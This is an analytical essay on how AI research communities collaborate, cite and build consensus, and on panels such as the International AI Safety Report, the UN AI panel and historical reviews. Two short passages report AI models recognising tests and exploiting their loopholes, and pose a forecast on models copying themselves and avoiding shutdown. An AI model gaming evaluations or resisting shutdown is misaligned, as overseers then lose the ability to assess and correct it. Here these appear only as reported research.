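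Roytburg and Miller's lists contain many such borderline terms. "Explainability" counts as safety, though fairness researchers also use it. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" count as ethics, even in a paper about preventing a catastrophe. In a test on 225 papers, the safety terms wrongly picked out 41.3% of the papers that were not about safety, and the ethics terms wrongly picked out 56% of those that were not about ethics. The language model was good at removing irrelevant papers afterwards, but the keywords still determined whether a relevant paper counted as safety or ethics.

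Authors are harder to label than papers, because 51% of the 4,564 authors had used both safety and ethics terms and counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But under their scoring, an exclusively safety author and an exclusively ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the paper's keywords would make at least one of them mixed. So the links between the two sides must involve mixed authors, presumably assigned to whichever side their keywords favoured. The network is less divided than the headline figure suggests, since half the people in it have worked on both subjects.

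The method also builds in some homophily, because an author's label comes from the author's papers and co-authors share papers. Two people who wrote all their papers together will always get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this connection from the comparison network but leaves it in the real one, so part of the difference between the two networks may come from the scoring.

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the groups. The figure in their results table is for authors instead of papers: 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. With shuffled labels, the figure is 86.4%. Most co-author networks depend on a few well-connected people, so this is hardly evidence that the connection between safety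 and ethics research is unusually fragile.

The paper's measure of distance is similarly ambiguous. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% could reach each other through co-authors within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could, so an ethics researcher was slightly better connected to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers. The evidence supports a preference for working within one's own group, but the gap between the groups is narrower than the paper's language implies.

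### What AI researchers cite

Citations can show whether people read work from fields they do not collaborate with. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analysed 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024. They measured the variety of each paper's references with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of references that go to field k. H is 0 if all the references go to one field, 0.69 if they are split equally between two fields, and 1.39 if they are split equally among four. Machine-learning papers averaged about 1.9, equivalent to citing six or seven fields equally. Other subfields averaged about 1.5, equivalent to four to five fields.

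The abstract describes growing reliance on outside disciplines, but the detailed results show that the variety of references stayed largely the same throughout the period. A high score may not mean much contact with distant disciplines. The classification treats areas such as information systems and signal processing as separate fields, so a paper could score well while citing only computing and engineering. Machine learning took about 30% of its references from statistical fields, and research on language processing drew on linguistics and psychology.

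Another citation study suggests that AI research draws on a narrower range of fields. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Eight of the ten fields these papers cited most were branches of computer science. The top ten fields received 77% of citations from papers with industry funding, 75% from papers with other funding, and 72% from papers that named no funder. These differences are small, and the funding labels come from acknowledgements. Company employees may not name their employer as a funder, so some industry research probably counts as unfunded.

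Earlier research, which Gnewuch and colleagues built on, tracked which subjects occurred together in arXiv papers and found signs that AI was becoming insular. *We Are Who We Cite*, a 2023 study by Jan Philip Wahle and others, raised the same concern about natural language processing. Both predate much of the recent growth in work on language models, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a description of the field today.

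AI researchers also tend to cite work from their own branch of the field. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced citations among 32,559 papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. In 2022–2024, papers in each branch cited that branch about twice as often as they would have if authors had chosen papers at random from the collection.

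Language papers make up 41% of the collection, so their ratio of 1.99 means that about 82% of their citations went to other language papers. Only about 2% went to vision papers, which make up 30% of the collection, a ratio of 0.06. Vision researchers cited machine learning papers slightly more than expected, with a ratio of 1.12. The overlapping expertise that Polanyi relied on therefore looks limited between language and vision, though the collection includes only one machine learning conference and the ratios count only citations between papers in the collection.

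AI also influences other disciplines. According to *When AI Meets Science* (2026), papers in other fields are more likely to cite computer science if they use AI. Papers with and without AI cite the remaining outside fields about equally often, except perhaps in parts of medicine. A biologist who adopts AI therefore seems to read more computer science and about as much from other disciplines as before.

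### How deeply researchers use other fields

Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026), in *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, tried to distinguish central references from decorative ones in 2,031 papers that apply language processing to social questions. In one of their examples of serious use, researchers set their software to keep pronouns rather than ignore them, because earlier work had found that people with depression use pronouns differently. A citation in a list of related studies would score much lower.

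Two specialists rated how deeply papers used 100 cited works, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sudharsan and colleagues then trained a model to estimate the same ratings from where each citation appeared and what it was for. The model put 64.1% of 34,956 pairs of papers and cited works at level 1 and 2.3% at levels 4 or 5. Authors generally used work from their own discipline more deeply than work from outside. They tended to take methods from their own field and use other fields to support claims or define terms.

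The model matched the specialists' exact rating only about 56% of the time, though it was rarely far off. The smaller, hand-labelled set of citations also complicates the result, because about 11% of its outside citations were a basis for the paper's own work, compared with 8% of its citations within the discipline. Since most citations of any kind are shallow, a shallow reference to sociology does not show that an author takes sociology less seriously than computer science.

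Computer scientists increasingly write about society without social scientists on their teams. They could be learning what they need by reading social science. The citations that Sudharsan and colleagues studied suggest that some do, but that authors seldom build a method on research from another discipline.

### Does separation do harm?

Roytburg and Miller think the split between safety and ethics weakens public policy. They argue that international reports on AI safety have focused on control and existential risk and largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics do not address long-term catastrophe. But official bodies with different mandates would produce different documents even if all their advisers wrote papers together. None of these studies compared the quality of research, or the safety of products, between more and less connected groups.

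Co-authorship also misses much of the contact that might matter. Safety researchers can read an ethics paper, argue with its author at a workshop or hire one of the author's students without creating a link in the co-authorship network. A philosopher on a company's staff might help write the rules for a model and never publish. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the groups.

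Some separation between disciplines may be useful. In Zollman's models, minority views lasted longer in less connected groups. Ethics researchers who do not collaborate with company safety teams may also feel freer to criticise them. This benefit disappears if the groups stop reading each other's work, because nobody then has to answer the criticism. Separation also does not help with problems that both groups overlook.

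A better test would track particular methods or mistakes. Researchers could pick techniques that began in safety research, such as tools for examining a model's internal workings, and record how long ethics researchers took to use them in audits for bias. They could compare this with how long the same techniques took to spread within safety research. A long delay would show that separation had hindered research, especially if the late adopters had spent the time inventing something similar. Researchers could also check how long one group kept using a flawed measure after the other had criticised it.

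Roytburg and Miller propose remedies modest enough to try without that evidence: conference tracks that require technical and social researchers to write together, review panels drawn from both communities, and tests of whether a model both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly. Requiring joint authorship would automatically raise the number of links between the two communities, so organisers would need another measure of success, such as whether mixed teams found problems that single-field teams had missed.

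### How reviewers and funders judge interdisciplinary work

Researchers may also stay within their own fields because working across fields hurts their careers. Fontana, Iori and colleagues describe contradictory incentives, in which researchers often need an interdisciplinary approach to obtain funding, but the evaluations that shape academic careers still follow traditional disciplines. A researcher could therefore win a grant for interdisciplinary work and later struggle to get a job based on that work.

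Many researchers believe that journals penalise interdisciplinary work. Studies of published papers cannot test this properly because they leave out rejected papers. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, distinguish a paper's topic from its knowledge base, the earlier research it draws on. A paper that uses psychology to improve a test of machine reasoning has a broad knowledge base, but its topic is AI. A paper about both machine reasoning and employment law has a topic that spans two fields.

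According to the University of Michigan's account (Hindi, 2025, *Study*), interdisciplinary knowledge was associated with success in publication, but interdisciplinary topics were not. One plausible reason is that an editor can easily find reviewers for an AI paper that borrows from psychology, whereas a paper on two subjects needs reviewers who understand both or trust each other's judgement. Researchers who write stronger papers may also read more widely, in which case the breadth of their references did not cause their success.

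These results come from journals, but AI researchers publish mostly at conferences. The ICLR records suggest that a paper's subject may affect its chances of acceptance even when scores are the same, but they don't show how papers that combine AI with another discipline fare. A conference could find out by comparing scores and decisions for such papers with those for similar papers on AI alone.

*Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) compared the citations received over five years by papers in other fields that did or did not cite AI research. In sociology and philosophy, papers that cited AI research tended to receive more citations, while in several other fields they received fewer. Engineering papers that cited AI research also tended to receive more, but among these papers, those with a higher share of AI references tended to receive fewer.

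## Surveys, expert panels and organised debate

Publication records show whom researchers write with and cite, but not what they think about AI or the checks on their work. Surveys collect these views directly. In expert panels and organised debates, participants also have to agree on a text or work out why they can't.

### Authors' opinions of their own papers

In 2021, before any reviews had come in, NeurIPS asked its authors how likely it was to accept each of their papers. It reminded them that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a median answer of 70%. NeurIPS later accepted 25.8%, so authors overestimated their chances almost threefold. The response rate was 26.7%, counting each author of each paper separately.

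Authors' low estimates of their papers' chances of acceptance were fairly accurate. Above about 35%, the estimates were unrelated to the outcome, so papers given a 90% chance were accepted no more often than those given 50%. Rastogi and colleagues scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the outcome, with acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. Men averaged about 0.40 and women about 0.44, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% for every paper.

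Authors with two or more submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution, with a response rate of 35.5%. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed about their order equally often. Some of the disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees that year may therefore concern papers that have no single correct ranking.

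Over 30% of the authors who responded had a higher opinion of their paper after reading the first reviews, and this was true for both accepted and rejected papers. However, only 12.3% answered that question, and papers that NeurIPS later accepted were over-represented, at 39.8% of the answers.

### Opinions on AI reviews and open reviews

In August 2025 the program chairs of ICLR 2025 sent a survey to the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers. Of the 4,102 people who started it, 2,385 finished. One question was whether conferences should provide official AI-generated reviews "to supplement human expert reviews". *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% were opposed. Area chairs and senior area chairs were slightly more favourable than the rest.

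People who had received AI reviews in the AAAI-26 pilot liked them better. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses, most of which rated the AI reviews as useful and more capable than expected. Authors were more positive than reviewers and area chairs. Experience with the reviews may have made people more favourable, but the two surveys also asked different questions of different groups. Someone can find an AI review useful and still not want a conference to issue one officially, and people who felt strongly about the pilot were probably more likely to respond. Most reviewers said that the AI review had not changed their evaluation of the paper. Since the pilot had no comparison group, this is some of the best available evidence on whether the AI reviews affected decisions, and it suggests that they usually didn't.

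The ICLR survey was mainly about openness. About 89% of respondents wanted conferences to publish at least the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27% wanted them to publish every rejected manuscript, as ICLR does. Their greatest fear was that the next conference's reviewers would find the old rejection and hold it against the paper. Among authors, 28.4% said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences for reasons like this. But without ICLR's policy, researchers could not have studied the conference's scores and reviews in such detail.

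### Review for harm before publication

In a 2019 survey, a strong majority of machine-learning researchers agreed that the field's institutions should review research before publication to assess its potential harms. Endorsing that principle is easier than accepting that a particular committee may block one's own paper. The survey predates ChatGPT and the NeurIPS impact statements, so opinion may have moved in either direction since.

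*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on 25 long interviews with AI researchers. The interviewees doubted that "red lines" (limits that developers promise not to cross) would work, and preferred measures that make research more transparent. They largely agreed that AI which automates AI research is a serious risk because it would bring on all the other risks sooner, but they disagreed about how likely it is. Staff at frontier AI companies regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues, with their managers' encouragement, while academics were consistently sceptical. Company staff may know more because they see the newest models, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations. Twenty-five interviews can't settle which explanation is right or show how common either view is.

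### How worried are AI researchers?

Surveys of AI researchers' fears give very different impressions depending on the question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of those invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), while only 3% of respondents named existential risk.

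In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them put it at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the question's framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

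The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. A question about one worry leaves out the second and third. Another 4% of O'Donovan's respondents named the alignment and control of AI, which overlaps with existential risk. When asked for a probability, people give a number even if they have never thought about it. There is therefore little reason to infer from the 3% figure that researchers dismiss catastrophe, or from the 5% figure that they are preoccupied with it. Both surveys are also at least two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

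The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Nearly all of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who think a risk is negligible seldom choose to work on it. Among those who gave an employer, nine worked at frontier AI companies and 102 at universities. Among those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two people were in Africa. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, which drew on AI researchers in general but, like the Delphi panel, does not represent the field as a whole. In that survey, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

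### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

Experts writing an evidence synthesis have to agree on a text, so they must give reasons for their views, which surveys don't require. The best-known synthesis on frontier AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition, which give the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

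More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues explain that outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate". This resembles peer review, except that no editor can reject the report. The chair is responsible for the text and also decides which criticisms to accept. The report's list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

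The report's sources do not have to be peer reviewed. The UK government's rules allow this because the field moves quickly, but they still require high-quality sources. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the writers judge quality by originality, impact and openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. Requiring peer review would exclude many of the documents in which companies describe their newest models, but accepting these documents makes the report partly dependent on what companies choose to disclose. For instance, its evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from the companies' own security analyses.

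In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are in a test or exploit loopholes in it. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed, whether the company or an outsider does the testing. The report doesn't recommend that governments require outside testing, because its rules forbid policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

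The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, and refers readers to a new United Nations panel for broader coverage. This may widen the division between AI safety and AI ethics that Roytburg and Miller complained about.

### The UN panel and the climate panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, over 2,600 people applied for its 40 places, and no more than two members may share a nationality. The panel covers opportunities as well as risks, but not military AI. Its members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. They serve for three years and plan a full report in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential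 benefits and big risks from AI*.

Supporters of both AI bodies often compare them with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988 and which has produced six major assessments. The three bodies settle disagreements differently.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair chooses the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's list | A bureau of experts chooses authors from nominations by governments and organisations |
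| Who settles the text | The chair | The panel's members | The authors, though governments go through the summary line by line |
| How dissent appears | In footnotes or an appendix | In a general remark that no member endorses every point | In graded statements of likelihood, alternative interpretations and attached comments |

IPCC authors meet repeatedly, without voting, until they reach an agreement they can give reasons for. Where they can't, they express their uncertainty in standard terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Once governments have approved the summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations, which gives it an influence that few scientific documents have.

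Governments do not have to approve the UN panel's findings. This protects its members from political editing, but a government can more easily ignore a finding it never approved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed, as a compromise, that an advisory council aim for consensus on the final report but be able to approve it by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. It argued that an AI panel would deal with a broader range of issues than a traditional scientific body. But the result of a vote on a scientific finding mostly reflects who is on the council.

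The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. Ressa told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), object that the report doesn't explain what counted as consensus or how members handled disagreements, and they would like it to set out competing views side by side. They also point out that the panel criticises companies for assessing their own models but bases many of its claims about AI's capabilities on evidence from those companies. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

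Part of the problem is that when governments created the panel, they could not agree on detailed principles for it and passed a vague resolution that left its working methods open, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel's finances. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry) but not the amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the report did not publish them individually. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing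 each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, would let readers judge such links.

Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be from separate groups. However, the UN panel considered a much wider range of subjects, and it was also pessimistic about outside assessment. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel as saying that the institutions needed for independent assessments of capabilities and risks "remain embryonic".

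### A proposal to build consensus at NeurIPS

Bommasani, one of the writers of the 2026 safety report, thinks that syntheses like it collect evidence and record where experts already agree, but that nobody helps experts reach agreement. Before the UN panel existed, Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS do this, because more than 16,000 people attended the 2024 conference in person and policymakers would respect its name. Bommasani considers the international AI summits too political for the job and other AI conferences smaller or less prestigious.

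NeurIPS could start with cheap pilots: a year-round working group, a special track for papers that compare conflicting evidence or survey researchers' views, and a public debate with surveys before and after the conference. Bommasani suggests two subjects on which lawmakers need technical help. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which methods qualify. Laws such as California's SB 53 apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and researchers dispute whether that threshold is a good guide to danger. Training computation is easier to measure than how people use a model after release, but information about use may reveal more about the risk.

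One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years, while others expect it to be an important but ordinary technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC's long effort, and that people with opposite forecasts can agree on how to measure things or which uncertainties to reduce first. This reply works for the two suggested subjects but less well for extreme risks, where experts disagree most. Critics of the IPCC, whom Bommasani cites, argue that its search for agreement favours expected outcomes that are well quantified and plays down unlikely disasters. An AI panel that worked the same way might say little about the outcomes that governments most need to prepare for.

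Industry influence is a harder objection. AI companies provide much of NeurIPS's funding, many of its attendees and some of its leaders, and they have a lot to gain from weak rules. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this influence in much the same way as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. But NeurIPS handles those conflicts by giving the paper to another reviewer, and it may have nobody without a conflict to consider whether the companies that fund it should be regulated. NeurIPS could at least fund the working group separately, publish its members' interests, and keep company employees from making up a majority.

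Some researchers want NeurIPS to stay out of policy entirely. Bommasani answers that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and that its peer review already serves as a public signal of which research to trust. The second point is weaker than it seems, because two NeurIPS committees often disagree about the same paper.

### Debates between people who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they differ and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried this with AI risk in 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were specialists in AI or in catastrophic risk, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

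At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Nearly all of the narrowing came from the worried group, and the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer would narrow the remaining gap of about 20 points by only one point on average. The two groups were much closer on the long run. The sceptics put the probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried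 group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. So a good part of the dispute was about how soon AI could do such damage and how people would respond in the meantime.

The institute picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so the result offers little evidence about how researchers in general respond to argument. The two groups also differed in profession, which makes it hard to tell whether expertise, forecasting habits or something else kept them from agreeing. The result does count against the idea that they disagreed only because they hadn't listened to each other. The institute has since set up a standing panel of more than 300 experts who make regular forecasts about AI. Over time, it can compare those forecasts with events and see whose judgement deserves more weight, which is impossible with a single survey about the year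 2100. Bengio and colleagues used the institute's research for the scenarios in their 2026 report.

Another exchange produced more agreement because it had a more modest aim. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and rapidly becoming far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues instead that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. In November 2025, authors from both sides published a list of points they shared. They agreed, among other things, that aligning AI with human intentions is an unsolved problem, that transparency and auditing are worthwhile, that governments should be better able to track what companies are doing, and that a secret, runaway improvement in AI would be bad.

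They disagreed on whether such an improvement would come, and how soon. But both sides could still support auditing, which is the kind of common ground Bommasani hopes to find. The statement is stronger evidence than its handful of authors might suggest, because each side was publicly known for disagreeing with the other. But it had no power over any company, and it is easier to agree that auditing is good than to agree on who should do it and what an auditor may see.

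### Open letters

Open letters have reached far more people than any of these exercises. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies continued training. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no specific actions, so they could sign it without changing anything at their companies.

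An open letter shows that its signatories publicly endorse a view, but not how common that view is, because nobody counts the people who read the letter and declined to sign. Pollsters have partly fixed this by asking defined groups whether they agree with the same sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two such polls. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the sentence, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The wording was identical, so the difference must come from who answered, when and in what setting. A similar poll of AI researchers, with a known response rate, would be more informative than many more signatures.

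Open letters are probably better at making an opinion respectable than at measuring support for it. Before 2023, researchers who spoke publicly about extinction risked looking eccentric. The signatures of prominent scientists and company heads reduced that risk, but they may also have pressured doubters to keep quiet, especially those who depended on the signatories for jobs or grants.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, were among the signatories. Most scientific panels only advise governments, but under this proposal a lack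 of consensus among scientists would be enough to keep the prohibition in force.

### Who would decide that scientists agree?

The October statement does not name a body to make that judgement, and existing bodies would make it differently. The chair of the safety report could declare a consensus over the advisory panel's objections. The UN panel could report a consensus without saying how many of its members had doubts, though the UN has said the panel will not set rules. NeurIPS could hold a survey, but the result would depend on the wording and on who replied.

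Suppose that 70 of 100 experts judged a plan for superintelligence to be safe. They would have a consensus under the two-thirds rule that the Oxford group proposed for the UN, but not under the IPCC's method of reasoned agreement, where the 30 dissenters would expect the final text to explain their reasons. The stricter method suits an irreversible decision for the same reason that giving every group a veto prevents most harmful releases in the model of the unilateralist's curse. It also has the same drawback, because a few people who would never accept any evidence could permanently block a safe project. A panel could reduce this problem by requiring dissenters to say in advance which test results would satisfy them, as the participants in the adversarial collaboration tried to do.

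The choice of experts could also decide the outcome. A panel made up mainly of people who work on AI risk would probably be harder to convince than a random sample of machine-learning researchers. Excluding company employees would remove the people with the largest financial interest in a favourable answer, but also many of those who know the systems best. Employees could instead give evidence and answer questions without taking part in the final judgement.

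Even a well-chosen panel would need evidence to judge. Scientists reached agreement on the climate by studying measurements and models open to researchers around the world. But much of the evidence about the most capable AI systems is held by the companies that build them, and testers already struggle to tell whether a model behaves the same way outside a test. A government that made scientific consensus a legal condition would therefore also have to give the scientists a right to examine the models and the companies' internal results.

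## Past cases of outside panels, research limits and delayed publication

Governments have acted on outside judgements of AI research by cutting its funding, not by banning it. The two best-known cases are a 1966 report on machine translation in the United States and a 1973 report on AI in Britain. Both were about whether the research was worth funding, not whether it was dangerous. Biologists considered the dangers of their own work in 1975, as did OpenAI in 2019, when it delayed releasing a language model.

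### ALPAC and machine translation

In the early 1960s the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation were funding research on translating Russian by computer. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964. Its final members were an executive from Bell Telephone Laboratories, a psychologist, a linguist, an AI researcher and two former machine-translation researchers who had lost faith in the field, as Hutchins (1996) explains in *ALPAC*. The committee could only advise the agencies.

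ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concludes that the United States had no useful machine translation and little need for it. About 500 translators were looking for work through the Washington employment service, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people who read human translations.

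Some of the committee's other evidence was weaker. The committee compared recent translations of ordinary scientific text with sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and found the older ones more readable. But the 1954 system could handle only a small set of sentences chosen for it, and two of the four newer systems were still prototypes. In another test, eight translators found correcting machine output harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. The main report quoted one of the unhappy translators at length.

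According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. But funding was already falling. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and the one at Georgetown, which the committee criticised by name, received nothing after 1963. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. They had set up the committee because they were worried about the lack of progress (Hutchins 2014), so they were probably prepared for a negative report.

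The report therefore didn't start the decline, but it probably deepened and prolonged it. Research kept advancing in Europe and Japan, while American researchers came to see an interest in machine translation as almost shameful. The academy's officials had feared that the report would also hurt related research, so they attached a letter in which the committee's chairman recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers.

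The committee was right that the translations were poor. The head of the Georgetown project told Nelson that "freely usable" machine translation would arrive within five years, which was far too optimistic. But the committee was wrong to consider only the US government's need for Russian documents and to overlook other languages and the needs of business. It also gave too little weight to speed. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited machine translations and were satisfied with them, because human translations took much longer to arrive.

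### Lighthill and British AI

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked one person to review artificial intelligence research: James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for work on fluid dynamics. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) describes the report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers, meant to prepare council members for more specialist reports. The council, not Lighthill, decided grants, and the computer scientist John McCarthy says in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the report's purpose was to help it do so.

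According to the Royal Society (2025), Lighthill approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but dismissed "pure" AI research, most of which aimed to build robots. One of his main arguments was that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the possibilities multiply too quickly. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step has 100 sequences to consider after two steps and 10 billion after ten.

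The council published the report together with replies from four scientists, including Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, in *Lighthill Report*). The BBC then televised a debate in which Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued against Lighthill. The critics got a fair public hearing, but only after the council had received the report. McCarthy's main objection was that Lighthill had left out the field's central purpose, studying how problem-solving works in general, whether in a brain or a machine.

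The government then ended support for AI research in most British universities, and many people have blamed Lighthill. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the beginning. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, so the council could have predicted that he would disapprove of robots that stacked blocks. American military funding for AI also fell in the mid-1970s, without an equivalent report. Lighthill's report probably affected how deep the British cuts were and where they fell, but some cuts were likely anyway.

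Lighthill was right about the limits of the methods of the time, but treating general-purpose AI as a dead end was a worse judgement. In 1983 Britain started a large new computing programme that included AI. Still, a reviewer in 1973 could be right that the field was stuck without knowing whether it would stay stuck, because the methods that eventually succeeded needed far more computing power and data than anyone had then.

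### The biologists' limits and the AI meetings at Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists in the field, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. The meeting had no legal power, but the participants agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and to put off the most dangerous ones.

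The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did have power, because it funded much of the research. In 1976 it issued detailed guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. Institutions that received its money for this work had to follow them and set up local biosafety committees. After the physician Martin Cline treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval, NIH withdrew some of his funding. Companies that paid for their own research did not have to follow these rules but complied voluntarily.

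The biologists' limits were enforceable because most relevant laboratories depended on the same funder. The rules were also specific enough to check, since an inspector can see whether a laboratory has the required safety cabinet. The voluntary pause is good evidence that scientists can stop promising work before anybody forces them to. It is less clear whether the meeting was needed to produce the rules, because NIH had already set up an advisory committee in October 1974 and might have regulated the work anyway. Nobody knows how many accidents the rules prevented. NIH relaxed many of them within a few years, when the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared.

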